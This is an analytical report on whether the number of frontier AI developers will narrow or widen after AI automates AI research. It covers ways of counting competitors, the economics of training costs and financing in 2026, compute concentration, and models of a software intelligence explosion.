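# Whether the number of frontier AI competitors narrows or widens after transformative AI

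## What counts as a frontier competitor, and which two moments are compared

A small group of mostly American and Chinese companies builds the world's most capable AI systems. They release new models every few weeks, and the leader changes often. Many researchers expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI, and nobody knows what happens to the group after that. It might shrink to one or two developers that the rest cannot catch, or grow if cheap copies and automated researchers let newcomers in.

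The number of frontier competitors bears on safety through race pressure, which is a developer's incentive to trade safety for speed because of its rivals. A company that skips a test because a competitor is about to launch is under race pressure, while one that skips it only to save money is not. The pressure increases with contest sensitivity, which is how much each month of head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

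### The two moments

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. That change would take years to show up in full, so a narrower marker is more useful for timing. The first moment is the point at which AI can do most AI research and engineering. The second comes later, when developers who have already automated AI research (using AI to design, test and build better AI) push to superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

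On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A federal document that uses the term may therefore be about any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot.

Whether the first moment has already come depends on how strictly it is defined. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a loose definition, a system that can meaningfully contribute to building frontier models. By that definition, the moment has arguably passed. An older definition, which they cite, requires a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Public models do not seem to meet it. The research organisation Epoch AI tested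 leading models on real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of the same kind, in which the models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments, a large part of research.

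Epoch does not train frontier models, though, so its tasks are only a stand-in for the work in question. The best systems are also not public. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict the next piece of text, where lower is better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads scores off the company's chart of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model, and about 0.73 for an unreleased model. Each company computes this score on its own data, so outsiders cannot use it to compare the companies' unreleased models.

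The fast route from the first moment to the second is an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, each round goes faster than the last, and the process eventually continues without people. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible. The second moment does not depend on it, since superintelligence could also come slowly.

Developers will reach each moment at different times. The first moment begins when the first developer gets there, and each follower arrives after a lag, the time in months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower on a given day, and the same lag means a larger gap when progress is faster. The top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose from 169 in late October 2026 to about 174 in late November. At that pace, a developer one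 month behind trails by about five points, compared with two or three at half the pace. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

### How to count competitors

A frontier competitor is a private or state developer close enough to the best existing system that it could plausibly reach the next stage first. Published counts differ because "plausibly" can be interpreted in many ways.

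Most people count firms. Field and colleagues used "frontier AI company" to mean five firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Counting the companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 gives 12, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some recent commentators count only two, but they disagree on which two. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, picks Anthropic and Google because both can raise or generate the money that the next models will need. Parekh picks Anthropic and OpenAI because their best public models tie on Epoch's index.

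Counting every project within a set lag of the leader stays closer to the definition, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results into one index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that in mid-July six developers had a model above 50 on that index, but only three had one above 55 and two had one above 58. The date matters as much as the threshold, because six weeks earlier only two developers had cleared 50. History gives some support to a cut-off of about three months, since a developer that close to the leader has a realistic chance of overtaking it. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023, but according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) the second-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

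National blocs are a third unit for counting competitors. A defence ministry may care only whether an American or a Chinese project reaches superintelligence first, and so count two competitors. This count would suit a world where governments run the projects, but it doesn't help in working out whether Anthropic hurries because of OpenAI, since both are American.

The effective number of competitors takes size into account. Take each developer's share *s* of some resource, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the total:

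N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Economists call the sum in the denominator the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and competition authorities use it to judge mergers. Suppose four developers hold 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent of the compute, meaning the chips that train and run models. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.36, and 1/0.36 is about 2.8. The four firms are therefore as concentrated as slightly fewer than three equal ones. The effective number falls to 2.6 if the two small developers merge and to 1.5 if the two large ones do, although a plain count of firms goes from four to three in both cases.

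The formula's result is only as reliable as the shares used to calculate it. It will also miss a small developer that has found a better method.

### Users and competitors

Diffusion is the spread of frontier capability to more developers or users, and much of the disagreement about the future of the field comes from confusing those two groups. A hospital that installs a strong model gains a capability but does not become a candidate to build the next model, which would take training compute, researchers (human or automated) and the money to repeat the process a few months later. Size alone does not make a company a competitor either. Pejic notes that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the world, work heavily with other developers' models instead of their own.

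According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Ten developers at most might take the lead. Consolidation means a fall in the number of frontier competitors through exit, merger, a growing lead or government action. It can happen while the number of users rises, and even if every phone has a cheap and excellent model.

After the first moment, the mismatch could be reversed. Of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on the narrower question of models that can speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models in-house, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a public model would help rivals, followed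 by scarce compute, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do its own research. Those who expected release pointed mostly to the need for revenue. If the majority is right about internal use, the public could lose sight of the most capable systems even if every developer stayed at the frontier.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make it easy to confuse competitors with users. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* treated the launch both as a challenge to American developers and as a cheaper option for everyone else. Moonshot's ability to train the model is evidence of a new competitor. Releasing the weights mainly adds users, and someone who downloads them becomes a competitor only if doing so helps them build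 their own next model sooner. It might well help once models can do AI research, because anyone with the weights and the chips to run them could then have the model do research for them.

### The frontier in December 2026

Three American developers lead. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google took the lead one day later with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 and was then open only to selected users. The order also depends on the skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic ahead in software engineering.

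In July, Google was not among the six developers above 50. It rejoined the group on September 30, when Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous model above its lightweight Flash line, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Anyone who had dropped Google from the list over the summer would have had to add it back within weeks.

Meta and xAI were also thought early in 2026 to have dropped out, but neither had, and both launched models in July that scored above 50 on the index. xAI merged with SpaceX, but 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese trade-press profile from August, still counts it among four American majors, a list that leaves out Meta. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 both beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of long office projects, and Muse Wonder had the best score of any model on a test of reading long documents. In late November, Muse Wonder ranked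 fourth on Arena, a site where users vote blind between two answers, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news portal. Votes measure what people like, which is not quite the same as ability, and on the broad October index Muse Wonder ranked below all three leaders. Pejic is probably right that Meta and xAI lack clout in the market, but both are close behind on capability.

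The strongest Chinese developers are Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, with Alibaba not far behind. Their distance from the lead is hard to measure. On Artificial Analysis's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the top in July, but its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 12 in October. Much of that change came from Artificial Analysis moving most of the index to private questions. On the previous version, the best Chinese model had trailed the leader by three points. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune to public benchmarks more aggressively than others. The larger gap is therefore probably more accurate. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on one of the index's nine tests, a set of tasks in a computer terminal.

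The table gives the count under each method. The two lag counts are estimates based on these scores and on the lag of open-weight models. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI estimated that lag at four months on average.

| Way of counting | Count | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, by access to capital (Pejic) | 2 | Anthropic, Google |
| Firms, by top score on Epoch's index (Parekh) | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
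| Projects within about three months of the leader | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Projects within about seven months | 7 or more | The same three, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, perhaps DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| National blocs | 2 | United States, China |
| Effective number, by business spending on model access | about 2.5 | Anthropic has 55 percent, OpenAI a little over half as much |

The last row uses market shares from Pejic, which measure customers. Compute would be a better basis, but companies disclose it only in part. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Those figures give an effective number of almost exactly two for the pair, but they leave out Google, which makes its own chips. The lag counts best fit the question of who might reach superintelligence first. They show three developers at the front and at least four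 more that could catch up with one good model.

### Two expectations

Some expect the group to shrink. Frontier models require enormous long-term spending on infrastructure, and Pejic argues that money often translates directly into model quality, so a developer without a steady source of capital could fall behind in a single market downturn. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock-market debut, and few other developers could raise that much. Automated AI research would then widen any existing lead, because the first developer to have it would keep it in-house and use it to build the next system sooner, while followers worked with weaker tools. Governments might reduce the number of competitors further by licensing only a few projects, merging them or taking them over.

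Others expect the number to grow, and several developments in 2026 support their view. The number of developers above one fixed score tripled in six weeks, and Artificial Analysis found that near-frontier performance became two to three times cheaper in eight days. Estimates that China was six to 12 months behind had reassured American officials, but Kimi K3 then matched models that had defined the American frontier only weeks before. Followers can download open weights or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing this on an industrial scale. Automated research would give latecomers the equivalent of a large staff of first-rate researchers, which is hard to hire, and states that do not want to depend on foreign AI could pay for everything else they need. People who hold this view can accept that the leaders will sometimes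 pull away, as Axios thought American developers might with the models they were building that summer, because they expect the others to catch up again.

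## Training costs and how many developers can pay them

Developers pay most of the cost of a frontier model before any customer uses it. That cost has grown quickly, and the argument that the number of competitors will shrink depends largely on the idea that fewer and fewer organisations will be able to pay it.

### Why high fixed costs favour few producers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of an AI model into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, is a fixed cost that is the same whether the model has one customer or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular field adds a much smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model is a variable cost, which rises with use but is very small per answer. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about a dollar for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) from one of its main models,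 which was probably close to its own cost.

A large developer can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which economists call economies of scale. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year building models, plus $1 to supply each unit of use. The developer that sells 20 billion units breaks even at $1.50 a unit, while the one that sells 5 billion has to charge $3. The larger one can charge $2, make a profit and take the smaller one's customers, which widens the difference in cost per unit.

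Economies of scope come from spreading the cost of training a model over different markets. The same model can draft a contract, find a bug and plan a holiday. A developer that sells only to lawyers has to recover a similar cost from them alone.

If these savings are large enough, the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. Water mains are the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street doubles the cost and adds little. Korinek and Vipra expect rising training costs to push AI toward natural monopoly, because a market of a given size supports fewer developers when each must spend more. They also expect better models to enlarge the market, and they leave open whether costs or the market will grow faster.

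The market for frontier models did not look like a monopoly in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In blind comparisons, users preferred the top model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months, and the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

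When firms sell near-identical products and compete on price, each undercuts the others until the price equals the variable cost, a result known as Bertrand competition, and none of them recovers its fixed costs. Fierce competition can therefore lead to concentration, as it did among many digital platforms, which lost money for years until most of them failed and the survivors could raise prices. Network effects contributed to that concentration, but Korinek and Vipra think they are weaker in AI, because ChatGPT mostly doesn't get better for each user as others join, the way a social network does.

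Price competition has since continued in a milder form. Discounts and cheaper model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, a small part of the $17 billion it took in, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating margin was still 15 percent, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, so customers evidently do not treat its models as interchangeable with cheaper ones.

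### The entry condition

A rough formula gives the number of developers a market can support. Let Π be the profit available to the whole industry in a year, meaning revenue minus the cost of running models for customers. Let F be what one developer must spend in a year to stay at the frontier, on training, experiments and researchers. A developer survives if its share of Π covers F, so the number of survivors is roughly

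N ≈ Π / F

The table starts with an industry that can support three developers and changes the two amounts.

| Case | Industry profit (Π) | Cost per developer (F) | Developers supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 billion | $20 billion | 3 |
| Profit triples, costs rise sixfold | $180 billion | $120 billion | 1 (the ratio is 1.5) |
| Both rise sixfold | $360 billion | $120 billion | 3 |
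| Profit rises sixfold, costs triple | $360 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

A sixfold rise in training costs reduces the number of developers who can pay them only if it outpaces growth in profit, or growth in revenue if margins stay the same.

Profit also depends on how many firms share the market, because competition lowers prices. In a standard textbook model, customers spend a fixed total S and firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each of N equal firms then earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F, and firms enter until N = √(S/F). With $100 billion of spending and a fixed cost of $4 billion, five firms survive. If spending quadruples, the number rises to ten, whereas the simpler formula would give 20. If firms with identical models compete only on price, two firms are enough to eliminate profit. Differences between models, such as OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's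 in software engineering, help keep both in business.

F depends on the leader's spending as well as on technology, because a developer must keep up with the leader to stay at the frontier. A leader with more revenue can choose to spend more. Economists call this kind of cost an endogenous sunk cost. It is the best reason to doubt that a booming market will bring in more competitors, since costs may rise to absorb the extra profit.

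After transformative AI, both developers' profits before training costs and the training cost each must cover (F) could grow very fast. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any cognitive work, the market for it would be the entire economy. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If developers together made $5 trillion in profit before training costs, that could support ten of them if F were $500 billion, or two if F were $2.5 trillion. F might well rise that high, because automated researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas.

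Costs cannot outgrow the economy for long, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the top developers use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A period in which costs grow faster than revenue would have to end, but it could last long enough to put several developers out of business.

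### What the frontier costs in 2026

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. By these estimates, the most expensive training run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. That is roughly a doubling every year. The estimates are quite uncertain and cover only the final run, the one that produces the released model.

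Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to final runs. The rest paid for small-scale experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. F is therefore much closer to $5 billion than to the cost of a single run.

Since then, spending has grown severalfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate F.

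A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, costs $38 billion up front. Most of that money comes from hyperscalers, the giant companies that own data centres and rent out much of the capacity. Mantell and Stewart put the hyperscalers' capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with $770 billion projected for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027.

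Revenue has grown even faster than costs, at least until recently. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold over that year, while their compute spending grew three- to fourfold. By the entry condition, the market had room for more developers at the end of the year than at the start.

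The balance is now less favourable. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in October and November, at about $50 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

Revenue is also far too small to cover every developer's costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $27 billion a quarter, but in the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI one of $13.5 billion. At their current rate of spending, their combined revenue supports fewer than two developers. OpenAI's costs already exceeded its revenue in 2025, when it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI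 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The others keep competing because their funders expect larger profits later or have another reason to pay. Investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Google and Meta can fund training with advertising revenue, and a government could fund it for reasons other than profit.

### Who controls the compute

Five American developers have the most compute, but they used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The range for Google DeepMind comes from Epoch AI's data on chip users. The figure for Meta assumes that about half of its chips went to frontier AI and the rest to tasks such as choosing what appears in Instagram feeds.

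| Developer | Compute at end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | Google's other businesses |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Customers, investors and lenders |
| Meta | About 1 million | Advertising |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | SpaceX, its parent company |

The middle values of these shares give an effective number of about 4.5 competitors, compared with about 2.5 based on business spending on model access. Compute was spread more evenly than customers, which is one reason Meta and xAI could return to near the frontier in July with few business customers.

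AI compute is probably becoming concentrated among fewer developers. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent after five. xAI has already agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for that and part of Colossus 2. This moves compute from a smaller competitor to a larger one, although xAI is also expanding Colossus 2 and can spend the rent on its own models.

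OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and rents some of it to Anthropic. A newcomer with enough money could also rent chips, since the five leading developers held less than half of the supply at the end of 2025. Newcomers will have a smaller share left to rent if the two largest developers keep expanding their compute faster than the supply grows.

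### A consolidation forecast, so far

In 2025 Trevor Chow, writing as tmychow in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, predicted that rising costs would leave only a few developers. His estimate uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. OpenAI's effective compute rose a hundredfold in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, with algorithms and physical compute each contributing a factor of ten. To keep up that pace, a model in 2028 would need about 300 times the physical compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train, so the 2028 model would cost about $19 billion.

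The developer would also need a data centre for the training run. A data centre lasts about four years and a run occupies it for perhaps three months, so Chow multiplied the cost of the run by 16 and got $304 billion. An estimate based on the cost of a real xAI data centre came to half that, $152 billion. Paying even the lower amount would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. Chow concluded that if AI kept improving with scale, most investments in frontier developers would end up worthless.

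Developers are building at that scale earlier than he expected. At $38 billion per gigawatt, his range comes to four to eight gigawatts. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasters who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, two years ahead of his date. But that capacity is spread over many sites, and much of it serves customers. His estimate of $19 billion for a single training run looks too high. If the record cost of a run keeps doubling each year, it will be a few billion dollars in 2028.

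He was most wrong about who could afford it. The hyperscalers together spent as much as his lower estimate in the first three months of 2026. They paid partly by using up their cash, and outside lenders supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI projected in June that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

The consolidation Chow forecast has not happened yet. Training has become enormously expensive, as he predicted, but it has not become unaffordable as soon as he expected. None of the five American developers in the table has left the frontier, and Chinese developers have moved closer to it. The forecast could still come true, since Chow's date is two years away and revenue has become concentrated in two companies.

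### The comparison with chip making

Chow's main precedent is chip manufacturing. By his count, 26 manufacturers in the early 2000s could produce chips at the 130-nanometre level, then among the most advanced. In 2020 only three could produce at 7 nanometres. A leading-edge factory cost about $4 million in the late 1960s and costs $20 billion or more today. A manufacturer that could not pay for one generation earned less from its older products and had even less money for the next. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, now has about two-thirds of the world market.

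An AI developer could fall into the same spiral, but the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls quickly, whereas a company that wants to make 7-nanometre chips still needs extremely expensive machines years after others first made them. By Chow's own figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold in two years, or about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, chips also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these improvements cut the cost roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240 million in a year and $60 million in two.

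This helps late arrivals but does not cover the cost of taking the lead. If costs fall fourfold each year, a developer that waits four months saves a bit over a third of the cost of the training run, and one that waits seven months saves more than half. Those savings assume that the developer also learns the better algorithms, whether from published papers, rivals' models or its own research.

A follower may save more on experiments, since it can skip ideas that the leaders tried and dropped. In their most recent reported years, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, 20 to 40 times as much. Z.ai is now among the developers within about seven months of the lead. If followers do skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. Denain and Wu found some sign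 of this at MiniMax, where the share was 23 percent, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. They found hardly any at Z.ai, where it was 12 percent, and three companies are too few to settle whether followers skip experiments.

Data centres are also easier to rent out or put to other uses than chip factories. xAI could lease one to a rival, whereas a factory for an outdated type of chip is of little use to a leading chip maker. Developers can therefore enter the market by renting and leave it without losing their whole investment, so the number of competitors is less stable than in chip making.

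The comparison fits better if a lag of even a few months rules a developer out. Falling costs help many developers stay a few months behind the leader, but those developers matter only if one of them can still reach the next stage first. They could lose that chance once AI does the research, if the same lag then means a much larger gap in capability.

### Financing as a cause of exit

A growing developer can run short of money even when every model pays for itself. Suppose a model costs $10 billion and brings in $20 billion over the following year. The model is profitable, but if the next one costs $40 billion, the developer is still $20 billion short. The faster costs grow, the more the developer depends on outside funding.

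For a while, outside investors seemed willing to finance spending far beyond a developer's revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, and if it stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom will cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5 percent on the unguaranteed part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

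In a similar arrangement, Google backs the rent on five data centres for Anthropic, which makes it Anthropic's competitor, supplier, shareholder and partial guarantor. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. That may be true for developers with such partners, but those without them would have to pay more for financing or borrow less.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, and in early November technology stocks had their worst sell-off since the pandemic, as investors began to fear that the data-centre boom would end early. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) also mentions a leadership crisis at Nvidia and a growing public backlash against data centres.

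On November 26, the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI borrowing was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. A year earlier, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had cited industry estimates of over $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, about half of it financed externally, mostly through debt. If share prices fell, lenders could take losses and might then refuse further loans.

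So far the strain has hurt OpenAI far more than Anthropic. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above its initial range, and Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is less than one quarter's operating loss, although such losses usually include stock-based pay and other non-cash expenses. By December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round and had put off any stock-market listing until 2027.

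Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and at the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It can survive a bad year, but several years of flat revenue would leave it with bills it could not easily reduce.

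A credit squeeze that hit all developers equally might not force any of them to drop out. F, the cost of staying at the frontier, is whatever it takes to match the leaders, so if they all had to halve their spending, F would fall too. The number of competitors falls when only some developers lose funding, and of the three leaders, OpenAI is currently the most exposed to this. If it fell behind, the number of developers within about three months of the front would drop from three to two.

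However, a lack of money does not always remove a competitor. When the start-up Inflection AI stopped competing in 2024, Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence, which left one fewer independent developer. But xAI is still launching models as part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion on the stock market in June.

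## Automated AI research and whether a lead grows

If a rival's AI becomes good enough at research to speed up its own improvement, a developer may lose its chance at the lead even if it can pay for its next model. Many people therefore expect the first developer to automate research to pull away. They may well be right if the lead is measured in capability, where a small lead could become enormous, but the same lead measured in months might not grow at all.

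### The software feedback loop

AI improves through more compute and better software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including model architectures, training methods, data, and the tools and prompts that surround a finished model. People still lead most of the work of improving it. If AI systems took over this work, each improvement would supply more or better AI researchers to find the next one. This software feedback loop could run on a fixed stock of chips.

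*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, analyses the loop in detail. They begin at the point where AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading developer. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the first such system could then run many copies. The number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands in early 2025, and they expected it to reach millions within a few years. The copies might be slow at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

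More researchers would speed up progress, but progress would keep accelerating only if new ideas did not become too hard to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would stop the acceleration before then.

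The dividing line is a doubling that takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Economists express the same condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A new ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as twice the efficiency would. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than one, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software quality. Each doubling of software takes

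2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 30 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even the first case improves software about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, so a fizzle could still be a very eventful year.

### The evidence for acceleration

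Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by using human research effort as a proxy for AI effort. The method compares how quickly software became more efficient with how quickly the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning from limited data by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Language models are the most relevant case, but Forethought had only a preliminary analysis of them, which suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

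These figures cover efficiency gains and mostly leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson adjusted for that and for improvements made after the main training run, which raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software gains came while researchers had more chips every year. The tipping point is near the middle of that final range. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite another estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50 percent.

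The adjustment for chips reflects the first of two bottlenecks that Eth and Davidson examine. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. A million automated researchers who share a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. But better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop the run once the result is clear.

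It is uncertain how far those savings would go. Some algorithms may work only at a large scale, and until now researchers have had a new scale to explore every year or two, each with its own easy discoveries. If the number of chips stayed fixed, they would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already found most of the easy ones.

The second bottleneck is training time. A frontier model takes about three months to train, which limits the pace if every step of the loop needs a new model. Developers could shorten training runs by using part of their efficiency gains for speed. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could cut a two-month run to three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for a stronger model. Improving a finished model also takes much less time than training a new one. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay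 an explosion without preventing it. That seems right, and it leaves compute for experiments as the more serious obstacle.

### Why the lag can stay fixed while the gap grows

Suppose two developers have the same compute, the same methods and equally good staff. Each one's capability, A, grows according to

dA/dt = A²

so a developer with twice the capability improves four times as fast. From a start at A = 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. The equation leaves out diminishing returns altogether. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is the limit of the formula above when *r* is very large.

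The follower starts 0.1 time units after the leader, so its capability is 1/(1.1 − t). If the leader's first doubling takes six months, a time unit is a year and the follower is about five weeks behind.

| Time | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2 times |
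| 0.95 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 3 times |

The follower always reaches each level 0.1 time units after the leader, but the leader advances more and more during that lag. If progress were exponential, with capability doubling at regular intervals, the leader's advantage would stay at 1.1 times. In a fizzle, it would shrink toward nothing.

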